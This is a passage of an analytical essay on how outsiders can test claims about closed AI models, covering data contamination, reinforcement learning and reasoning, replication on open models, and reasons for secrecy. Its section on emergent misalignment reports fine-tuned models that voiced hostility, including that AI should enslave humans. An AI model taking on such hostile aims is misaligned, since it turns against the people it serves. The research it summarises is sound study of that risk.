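A Google spokesperson then made the narrower claim that PaLM had trained on Bengali text but that nobody had trained it to translate. This is more plausible, but the training data could still have contained translations. Later in 2023, Google researchers led by Eleftheria Briakou searched the data and found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, covering at least 44 languages. When they trained smaller models without this material, the models translated substantially worse, although the effect was smaller in larger models.

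PaLM had learned Bengali from Bengali text, and it had probably learned to translate partly from translations that nobody had deliberately included. The developers may well have been surprised by how good its translations were, but that would make the ability "emergent" in a different sense. Outsiders could correct the original claim within days because Google had published a list of the languages in the training data, but only people with access to the data itself could look for the translations. OpenAI has published no such list for GPT-4, so a similar claim about that model might never have been corrected.

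### The naming game

Some claims are about what groups of models do together. In the *naming game*, members of a population meet in random pairs. Each picks a name without knowing the other's choice, and the pair succeeds if the names match. Researchers use the game to study how people settle on shared conventions, such as which word to use for an object.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of the same language model play this game. Each copy chose from ten letters, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt showed each copy its last five rounds but didn't mention that it belonged to a population. They ran the experiment with three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, the whole population settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds.

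Populations also preferred some letters even when individual copies had no significant preference at the start. In one experiment with the letters M and Q, a copy chose M 85% of the time after a certain history of two failed rounds, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped. Small asymmetries like this accumulated as the copies interacted, until one letter usually won.

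*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes two objections. First, the simulation included a rule that made players keep only the last matching word after a success, so their reuse of that word was trivial. Second, the models' training data probably included descriptions of such games, so the models could be reproducing published results.

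To test the second objection, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked whether they recognised the set-up. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat the choice. They were worse at predicting how the game would end, though many did so correctly. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the experiment could not show whether the conventions arose spontaneously or repeated the training data.

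*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), from the original research team, says that the rule about keeping the last match is a standard part of the naming game and doesn't make agreement across a population trivial. If many pairs each settle on a different letter and stick to it, the population will never agree.

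They also repeated the recognition test, this time asking how many players the game had. Every model answered two every time, so the models showed no sign of drawing on the published research about naming games in large populations. And a model that knows a match is worth repeating still can't infer from that which of ten equivalent letters will win.

Flint Ashery and colleagues reported two further results that are hard to explain as a memorised script. When they added a small group of copies that always used a different letter, the group could convert the whole population if it was large enough. Some populations of Llama 3.1 also switched from an established letter to another without such a group, while other models did not.

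Much of the disagreement comes from the word "emergent". Flint Ashery and colleagues use it to mean that order appears across a population from local interactions, without anyone directing it, and their evidence supports that claim. Barrie and Törnberg ask whether the models learned their behaviour from training data. The models probably did learn the basic strategy that way. Their training data could have included descriptions of coordination games, and the prompt told them that matching earned points. Much simpler programs with no information about the research also reach agreement in this game, so agreement by itself is weak evidence of either a new ability or contamination.

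The later paper *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removes some of the doubt. It describes a version without explicit rewards, in which copies of GPT-4o still reached agreement. Explicit rewards were therefore not essential, although the models may have recognised this version too.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a study by Flint and others showing that the outcome depends on population size. Different runs can end with different words in small populations, but above a certain size, every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. That size ranged from two to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. For the large populations, the study used simplified simulations of the models. This result weakens the reply's point that the winning letter varies from run to run, since that may not hold in larger groups.

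Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a serious problem in other experiments. They also tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse. When they asked the models how they made their choices, most cited the published research.

### Partial remedies

Researchers have several ways to reduce the risk of contamination, and each misses something.

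A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. Such questions guard well against exact copies, but the model may have seen older questions with the same solution. The cutoff date may also be unclear, because companies continue to train and update models after pretraining. In addition, a chatbot with web access can look up recent answers.

Researchers can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Rogers and Luccioni cite a study that found ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on older benchmarks than on new ones, which suggests contamination. Shapira and colleagues saw the same pattern in theory-of-mind tests but pointed out that researchers tend to write harder tests as models improve, so a lower score on a newer test may only mean that the test is harder.

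**Altered questions.** If a model relies on memorised answers, small changes to the question should cause it to fail. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe a test called Blocksworld, in which the model must plan how to rearrange coloured blocks. GPT-4 solved at most 35.6% of the problems, compared with 78% for people. When the researchers replaced the familiar terms with unrelated words but kept the logical structure, GPT-4 solved 0% without an example and 2% with one.

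That was strong evidence against a general planning ability in GPT-4, but the result is dated, since OpenAI's o1 did far better on both versions in 2024. Altered questions can also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. People, too, would probably find a puzzle made of arbitrary words harder to follow. Once researchers publish the alterations, later models can also train on them.

A correct answer to an altered question can show that a model did not simply recall the answer, but the model may have learned the method from thousands of similar problems. Altered questions are therefore more useful for testing how general an ability is than for finding out where it came from.

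**Statistical tests for training membership.** Researchers can also try to infer from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on, so an unusually low loss on a test question may mean the question was in the training data. It is hard to decide what counts as unusually low, because a model can also predict a common phrase well without having seen that document.

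Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, note that these tests usually need calibration and that researchers dispute how reliable they are for language models. The tests may also miss a paraphrase of a test question, since they look for a particular text. Most also require output probabilities, which few closed models provide in full.

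**Searchable training data.** Outsiders don't have to guess what a model was trained on if they can search its training data. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 is one of the few strong models that allow this. Barmina and colleagues built an index of its pretraining data, about 6 trillion tokens. Building the index took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time, and it occupies 52 terabytes. Their software can find every stretch of the model's output that appears word for word in the data. When they tested it with 360 passages copied from the training data of OLMo and two smaller models, it found the exact text every time.

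They used the index to measure how often the three models copy. When they gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training document, the longest copied stretch in its continuation averaged between 25 and 32 tokens. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the average was between 13 and 18. The models also copied a lot when given no prompt or a single common word, but mostly licences, code and templates that appear many times in the data.

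So these models rarely recite a long passage when prompted with an ordinary sentence. That is some evidence against the idea that language models only copy, but it doesn't show that their abilities are untrained, because a model can learn a skill from examples without repeating any of them. A search for exact matches misses paraphrases, translations, and different problems with the same solution. Even when it finds a match, the model may have learned the answer elsewhere.

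Researchers can combine these methods. If a model answers recent questions correctly, still succeeds when the questions are altered, and was trained on data with no close match to them, memorisation is unlikely to explain its success. The model may still have learned the skill from related material. To rule that out, researchers have to train a new model without that material, as Marosi and Antal did for chess.

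### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematics is the clearest case in which an outsider can verify what a closed model has produced. A computer-checked proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. Experts still have to check that the formal statement matches the claimed result, but they don't need to know anything about the model. A closed model can therefore be used to show that an ability exists.

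OpenAI released such a proof on 26 October 2026. It establishes that the pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, which concerns the least energy a particle in the theory can have, was still open in late November.

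A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the Existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also found that the proof rests on earlier human work that had not received proper credit.

These findings are compatible, because a theorem can be new and its proof correct even if important ideas in it came from other people. The proof checker could not have detected the missing credit, because it checks only logic, not who first had an idea. It also can't show how much help people gave the model, or how many attempts failed before one succeeded.

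### Can anyone refute a claim that a model reasoned?

Some months before OpenAI's proof, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel argued in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) that current claims about AI discoveries are not properly scientific. The paper contrasts the view that language models reason their way to new results with the view that they retrieve other people's work and present it without credit, which in science amounts to plagiarism. The same proof could support either view, depending on whether the training data contained a near-duplicate.

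Mossel relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be refutable, meaning that some observation could show it to be false. To refute the claim that a model reasoned, a critic would need to show that the model had retrieved the answer. Mossel argues that critics can't do this because the company keeps the training data private.

Mossel describes three further problems. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Reports of discoveries usually leave out the full conversation, so readers can't tell how much the human researchers contributed. Researchers also seldom report failed attempts or show what the same people could have achieved without AI, which makes it hard to judge how much the model helped.

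Mossel also thinks that ordinary use of chatbots can hide plagiarism. A researcher might ask a model whether a result is known, get the answer that nothing was found, and announce the result as new. The original author then gets no credit, even though nobody lied.

For any discovery credited to AI, Mossel therefore wants four things to be public:

- the code used to train the model;
- the full training data, in searchable form;
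- the model's architecture and weights;
- the complete record of prompts and answers that led to the discovery.

Mossel considers the training data perhaps the most important of these and mentions IBM's Granite models as a rare case where the data, training procedure and model are all public.

The refutability argument is too strong when applied to novelty. Anyone can refute a claim that a result is new by finding an earlier publication that contains it, without seeing the training data. In Mossel's own examples, outsiders could challenge an announcement by working from the published results. DeepMind's AlphaTensor reportedly discovered new methods for multiplying matrices, and other researchers showed that standard search techniques could find some of them. After DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures from its GNoME project, two materials scientists argued that many were unstable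 or trivial variations on known compounds.

Mossel could reply that the earlier source might be obscure, unpublished or in another language. This objection is serious for a minor lemma, which few people would recognise, but much weaker for a famous problem that experts have worked on for decades. If a full solution had been in the training data, at least one of those experts would very likely have known about it. Parts of the solution could still have been there, as the Yang–Mills committee's finding on credit shows.

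Whether a model *reasoned* is harder to test than whether its result is new, and Mossel's argument is stronger on this point. But a proof can involve both reasoning and retrieval. Mathematicians routinely combine known results to prove something new, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues' idea of extrapolation allows for a similar mixture in language models. Mossel accepts that the truth may lie between the two accounts. If so, asking which steps of a proof have known sources would be more useful than asking whether the whole proof is reasoning or plagiarism.

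Uncredited overlap doesn't prove copying. Two people sometimes discover the same result independently, and a model could in principle rediscover one that was missing from its training data. Open data would help settle such cases, but not all of them. Mossel acknowledges that the relevant passage might be hard to find because it is in a different formulation or language, which is close to Rogers and Luccioni's point about similarity.

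Requiring all four items to be published before accepting a theorem would be very demanding. Nobody asks human mathematicians to list everything they have read, and a correct proof is useful whatever its origin. The requirement is more reasonable for a claim about the model, such as that it found the proof by itself or that nobody had taught it the method. The record of prompts and answers, along with a count of failed attempts, would help most in checking the first claim. A company could publish both without releasing its weights or training data.

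## Testing claims about closed models on open ones

When a company publishes its prompts and failed attempts, outsiders can better judge how much its model did alone, but they still can't look inside the model or retrain it. Many researchers study an open model instead. For example, if a company credits a new ability to a particular training method, researchers can train an open model in a similar way. If the ability appears again, that supports the company's claim, and the researchers can then run experiments on the open model that they couldn't run on the original.

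Testing a claim about a closed model on an open one is replication rather than reproduction, because the model is different. Biologists similarly test drugs on mice, and AI researchers have borrowed the term *model organism* for a model they build to study a behaviour. Mice are useful partly because biologists know a lot about how mice differ from people. But the important differences between an open and a closed model lie largely in their training, and the company keeps the closed model's training private. Millière and Buckner warn that findings on smaller open models may not apply to the largest commercial ones, because some gains may appear only at extreme scale.

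### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it gave few details and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. Outsiders could confirm that o1 was good at mathematics and programming, but they could not confirm how it had become good at them.

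The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, in January 2025. R1-Zero is more useful for studying where reasoning comes from, because DeepSeek trained it without the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that DeepSeek started from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and applied reinforcement learning directly, rewarding correct answers in the required format. Researchers call this approach *zero-RL*.

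DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers without being shown how to solve it, and a program scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and a right answer scores 1, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable.

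As training went on, R1-Zero's answers became longer and more accurate. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider what it had written, often with phrases such as "wait".

R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning with simple rewards can turn a pretrained model into a strong reasoner. That makes OpenAI's brief account of o1 more believable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used the same method. The "aha moment" is a separate claim about where a behaviour came from, and outsiders could test it because DeepSeek had also released the base model.

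### Was the "aha moment" new?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for self-reflection in six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. They gave the models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sampled many answers to each. They searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer really contained self-reflection. Nearly all the base models already showed some self-reflection. For example, one answer from DeepSeek-V3-Base included the words "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

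R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but reflecting didn't reliably make it more accurate. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Reflection may still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches, which this comparison could not detect.

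They also found that a bias in GRPO was one reason for the longer answers. GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer evenly over its tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this bias while training a small Qwen model from Alibaba, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy stayed about the same. The bias is unlikely to explain all of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, because its right and wrong answers both became about eight times longer than the base model's.

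Other groups got mixed results. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) recounts that most attempts to copy DeepSeek's method produced self-reflection after reinforcement learning, but one produced complex self-correction without human-sounding phrases such as "Wait, wait." *SRPO* (2025) found little sign of checking early in training, then a gradual increase. These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' if reflection is rare in some base models and reinforcement learning makes it common. They don't show whether reinforcement learning can produce reflection in a model that has none.

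Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, came closer to answering this by tracing the word "wait" through the training of open models. They examined 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models that almost never wrote the word. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the models still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. In one of those 17, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the word appeared four times in 2.4 million tokens.

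The word usually came from training data. Kou and colleagues studied 14 models that developers had made by fine-tuning base models that didn't use the word on *reasoning traces*, which are worked solutions written by other reasoning models. Thirteen of them began to use it. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 comes with checkpoints from each training stage, so they could see when the word appeared. It was nearly absent after the main part of pretraining but appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after *mid-training*, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen data, which for OLMo 3 included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13 per 1,000 tokens.

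The one exception among the 18 runs started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. After reinforcement learning, this model wrote "wait" about once every 3,400 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, but Alibaba's description of pretraining doesn't make clear whether the data included reasoning traces.

A model can check its work without writing "wait", so counting the word does not directly measure checking. Liu and colleagues had left it out of their search because it produced too many false matches. Kou and colleagues therefore tested whether the word indicated error-checking by inserting arithmetic errors into half-finished solutions. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo 3 wrote "wait" soon after 47% of the errors and 20% of correct steps. Afterwards, it did so after 74% of the errors and 25% of correct steps. In this model, at least,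 the word was a sign of error-checking, and reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to errors.

Together, these studies make it likely that self-reflection in R1-Zero began in pretraining and became more common through reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on English mathematics problems, but not R1-Zero, which is about twenty times larger.

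### Did reinforcement learning add any abilities?

Reflection is only a style of working, so a separate question is whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models can't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model many tries at each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one try succeeded. This measure is called *pass@k*, where *k* is the number of tries. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries.

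The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after 450 steps of GRPO. Yue and colleagues divided Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, into a training set and a test set.

| Problems | One try, before | One try, after | 256 tries, before | 256 tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, training set | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, test set | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
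| MATH-500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more likely to succeed on the first try, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. The same pattern appeared with other models, including Llama 3.1, and in programming and visual reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a Qwen base model solved 23 given enough tries. The version with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

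With hundreds of tries, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. But when Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

The result's practical importance depends on what someone means by saying that a model "can" solve a problem. A user who asks once will see a large improvement, but one who can check 256 answers automatically will see almost none. The second comparison matters more for claims about where the ability came from, because it indicates that most of the ability was present before reinforcement learning began.

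These training runs were short, however, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer ones would give a different result. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps and reported that it could then solve some tasks the starting model had failed at every attempt. Reinforcement learning may add abilities if it runs long enough, but outsiders don't know how long OpenAI trained o1.

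Liu and colleagues showed how much pretraining affects the gains from reinforcement learning. They applied the same reinforcement learning to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B with different pretraining and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests. The ordinary version rose from 3.3% to 6.8%. A version with extra pretraining on mathematical text rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. A third version, which they had also trained on questions joined to their answers, rose from 0.1% to 20.7%. Someone who saw only the third version's scores would probably have credited reinforcement learning with nearly all of the improvement.

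### Rewards from a coin toss

Most of these studies used Qwen models, which turned out to be a risky choice. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

The same trick failed on other model families. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. It describes three competing explanations for the Qwen result:

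- **Amplified habits.** GRPO limits how much a single training step can change a token's probability. The ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this limit, called clipping, can strengthen habits the model already has even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which seems to help it.
- **Contamination.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark that was not in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
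- **Model strength.** The effect of clipping may be too small to matter, and strong models from other families sometimes improve too.

The dispute over contamination depends largely on data that nobody outside Alibaba can see. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its experiments were uncontaminated because its training problems came from none of the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. But that list may be incomplete. The paper also notes that Alibaba has acknowledged possible contamination, because some training and test problems in MATH are very similar.

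Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, underestimated how well the original models could do. This can easily happen because scores can depend heavily on the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Alibaba's standard prompt, 69.0% with the bare question, and 0% with DeepSeek's prompt. Dropping the standard prompt therefore raised the score by 18 points without any training, almost as much as training with random rewards did.

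Qwen models may not be the only ones that can improve when trained with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, a fully open model, and tested them on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. Early checkpoints barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some runs that started from mid-training checkpoints reached high accuracy even with random ones. The effect of random rewards seems to depend partly on how far a model's training has progressed, so a single test on a finished model can give the wrong impression of its whole family.

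Judging by the open models, it is plausible that pretraining gave o1 much of its ability and that reinforcement learning made that ability reliable. But OpenAI may have done something different, such as starting from reasoning written by people. Outsiders can't tell which happened without o1's base model, which OpenAI has not released.

### Emergent misalignment

The next case began with outside researchers experimenting on a closed model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful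 or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

"Emergent" here means that nobody trained the model to be hostile in general. The team could support this claim better than most, because they had chosen the fine-tuning data themselves. They also ran a control in which the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on these examples produced almost no general hostility, so the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

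Researchers couldn't see what had changed inside GPT-4o, so they turned to open models, where the effect was weaker. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the open model that behaved most like GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time after training on the same code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that the weak effect was partly due to the data. They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Open models then gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues later reported rates of up to 50% in GPT-4.1.

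Results from open models confirmed that the effect exists and is not peculiar to OpenAI's models, but they did not reliably indicate its size. Relying only on the Qwen result with insecure code would have meant underestimating the effect in GPT-4o by a factor of about four, while relying only on the results with bad advice might have meant overestimating it.

The open models were more helpful for finding a mechanism. Turner, Soligo and their colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in a Qwen model that accompanied the misaligned answers, and suppressing it made those answers much rarer. In the same month, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, reported a similar pattern in GPT-4o, which was most active on text in the voice of morally dubious characters. This is about the best outcome a test on an open model can have, because someone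 with access to the closed model confirmed the result. But only OpenAI could confirm it, and outsiders won't be able to repeat even the original experiment through the company's self-serve fine-tuning once that closes.

### Anthropic's introspection experiments

Outsiders could at least observe emergent misalignment in the closed model, but they can't do the same for the behaviour in a claim Anthropic made in October 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as "bread", and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

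Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and position. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. A model that was guessing could not have named the right concept so often. Claude also often reported an injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own text.

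Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this on Claude, since the experiment requires access to the model's internal activity. Several groups have tried it on open-weight models:

- Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same figure of 20% from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than Claude. But performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example by asking the model to pick the concept from a list.
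- Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It nearly always denied that anything had happened, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detection. When they added an accurate explanation of how such introspection might work to the prompt, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to about 39%, with very few extra false alarms.
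- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in open-weight models across a range of prompts. The ability came from post-training, and some methods of post-training produced it while ordinary fine-tuning on examples did not.

These studies make Anthropic's basic result more credible, because similar behaviour appears in models that Anthropic did not build. They are also evidence against the idea that only very large models can do this. Their results differ on how robust the ability is, and the Qwen result shows that researchers can miss it if they look only at a model's answers. It remains unclear whether "introspection" is the right word. A model could detect that something is unusual without having any general access to its own states, and the failures on slightly different tasks are some evidence for this.

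### How far behind are open models?

An open model can replace a closed one in a test only if it is capable enough to show the behaviour being tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or about 8 points. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, and the best closed model released in April scored 159.4.

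Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By his calculation, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap also varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The gap may be wider on tests with private questions, because developers can't easily tune their models to those questions.

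A delay of a few months is not a serious problem for most scientific questions. It matters more when a government or a customer has to decide whether to trust a model that is already in use. The index also gives only an average delay, and a particular ability may appear in open models earlier or much later than that.

The lag is much longer for fully open models, which researchers need to study where abilities come from. Michaelov and colleagues warn that undisclosed contamination can distort results even when a model's weights are public. In the random-reward experiments on Qwen, for example, researchers could download the model and run any test on it, but still could not agree on why it improved.

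Two models can also get the same benchmark score after very different training. A small lag therefore doesn't show that an open model resembles a closed one in the ways that matter for a particular claim.

### Open models that learned from closed ones

A replication is more convincing when the two models are independent. Many open models, however, were trained on the outputs of the closed models they are used to check, a practice called *distillation*. If a distilled model behaves the same way as its teacher, it may have copied that behaviour.

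Studies of reasoning show how effective this copying is. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1. The distilled model solved more problems than the base model no matter how many tries each had, unlike the version trained with reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on reasoning traces nearly always picked up the word "wait". A researcher who didn't know about the fine-tuning could easily have taken either result as a sign that the models had developed reasoning on their own.

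Some research on the "aha moment" has this weakness. *Understanding Aha Moments* compares models that have "aha moments" with models that don't, but the ones that do are small models distilled from R1. The comparison can show how the behaviour works once a model has it, but not how R1-Zero acquired it.

Outsiders often can't tell whether distillation has happened. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model's pretraining data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the model might have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not included this text on purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect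 more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If this is right, the maker of the leading open-weight model has trained on the outputs of one of the closed models researchers would most like to check.

Distillation is a serious problem for claims about where a way of reasoning came from, because a model can learn to reason that way from another model's text. It matters less for emergent misalignment, where researchers supply the fine-tuning data and compare the model before and after fine-tuning. In the introspection experiments, a model could have learned from Claude's outputs to say that it notices an injected thought, but it could not have learned which concept a researcher would inject.

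Fully open models aren't free of distillation either, since OLMo 3's training data includes reasoning traces from other models. But researchers can find those traces in the data and see which behaviours appeared after the developers added them.

### What a failed replication shows

The choice of open model affects how much a replication should change a reader's confidence in a claim about a closed model. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader gives a company's claim about its closed model a 50% chance of being true, and a similar open model would show the behaviour 70% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A successful replication then raises the probability to 70%, and a failed one lowers it to 30%.

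The same results are much weaker evidence if the open model is a poor substitute. If distillation would make it show the behaviour 60% of the time even when the claim is false, a success raises the claim's probability only to 54%. If the model is so weak that it would show the behaviour 10% of the time when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, a failure lowers the probability only to 49%.

A test on an open model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO for 400 steps on the same OLMo 3 base model that the Allen Institute had used. Their training made the word "wait" slightly less common, whereas the Allen Institute's had made it more common. Kou and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model to write "wait" and then applied reinforcement learning, after which the word did not appear once in 3 million tokens. If two recipes for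 the same kind of training can have opposite effects on the same model, a failure with one recipe is weak evidence about what a company's secret recipe does.

Prompts can also make a capable model appear to fail. A researcher who tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B only with DeepSeek's prompt would have concluded that it could not do mathematics. The Qwen model in the introspection study would have looked incapable if the researchers had relied on its answers to the original prompt.

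A failed replication on an open model is much stronger evidence against a general claim than against a company's claim about its own model. The failures on Llama and OLMo 2 refute the general claim that reinforcement learning improves reasoning in language models even when the rewards are random, so its supporters have to specify which models they mean. A company that claims only that its own model behaves in a certain way can always reply that the open model was too small or trained differently.

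## The case for withholding information

A company could settle many of these disputes by publishing more about its own model, but companies have reasons not to, and some are good. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding details of the model's size, data and training.

OpenAI's explanation for withholding information covers three arguments. Publication could help people misuse AI, it could speed up rivals and make everyone less careful, and it could let rivals copy work that OpenAI paid for. A fourth possible reason, which OpenAI didn't give, is that describing the training data could expose a company to lawsuits. These reasons apply to different kinds of information, so a company may have a good reason to withhold one thing but not another.

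### Preventing misuse

The clearest recent case is in cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's new *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They want everyone to adopt those standards quickly.

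The argument for withholding the methods has three premises:

1. The methods would give attackers something they don't already have.
2. Attackers would gain more from publication than defenders would.
3. Secrecy will keep the methods from attackers for long enough to matter.

Information helps attackers only if it is new to them and they have something to use it on. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two new attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other works on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in production, so Anthropic could publish both at little risk. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people rely on now.

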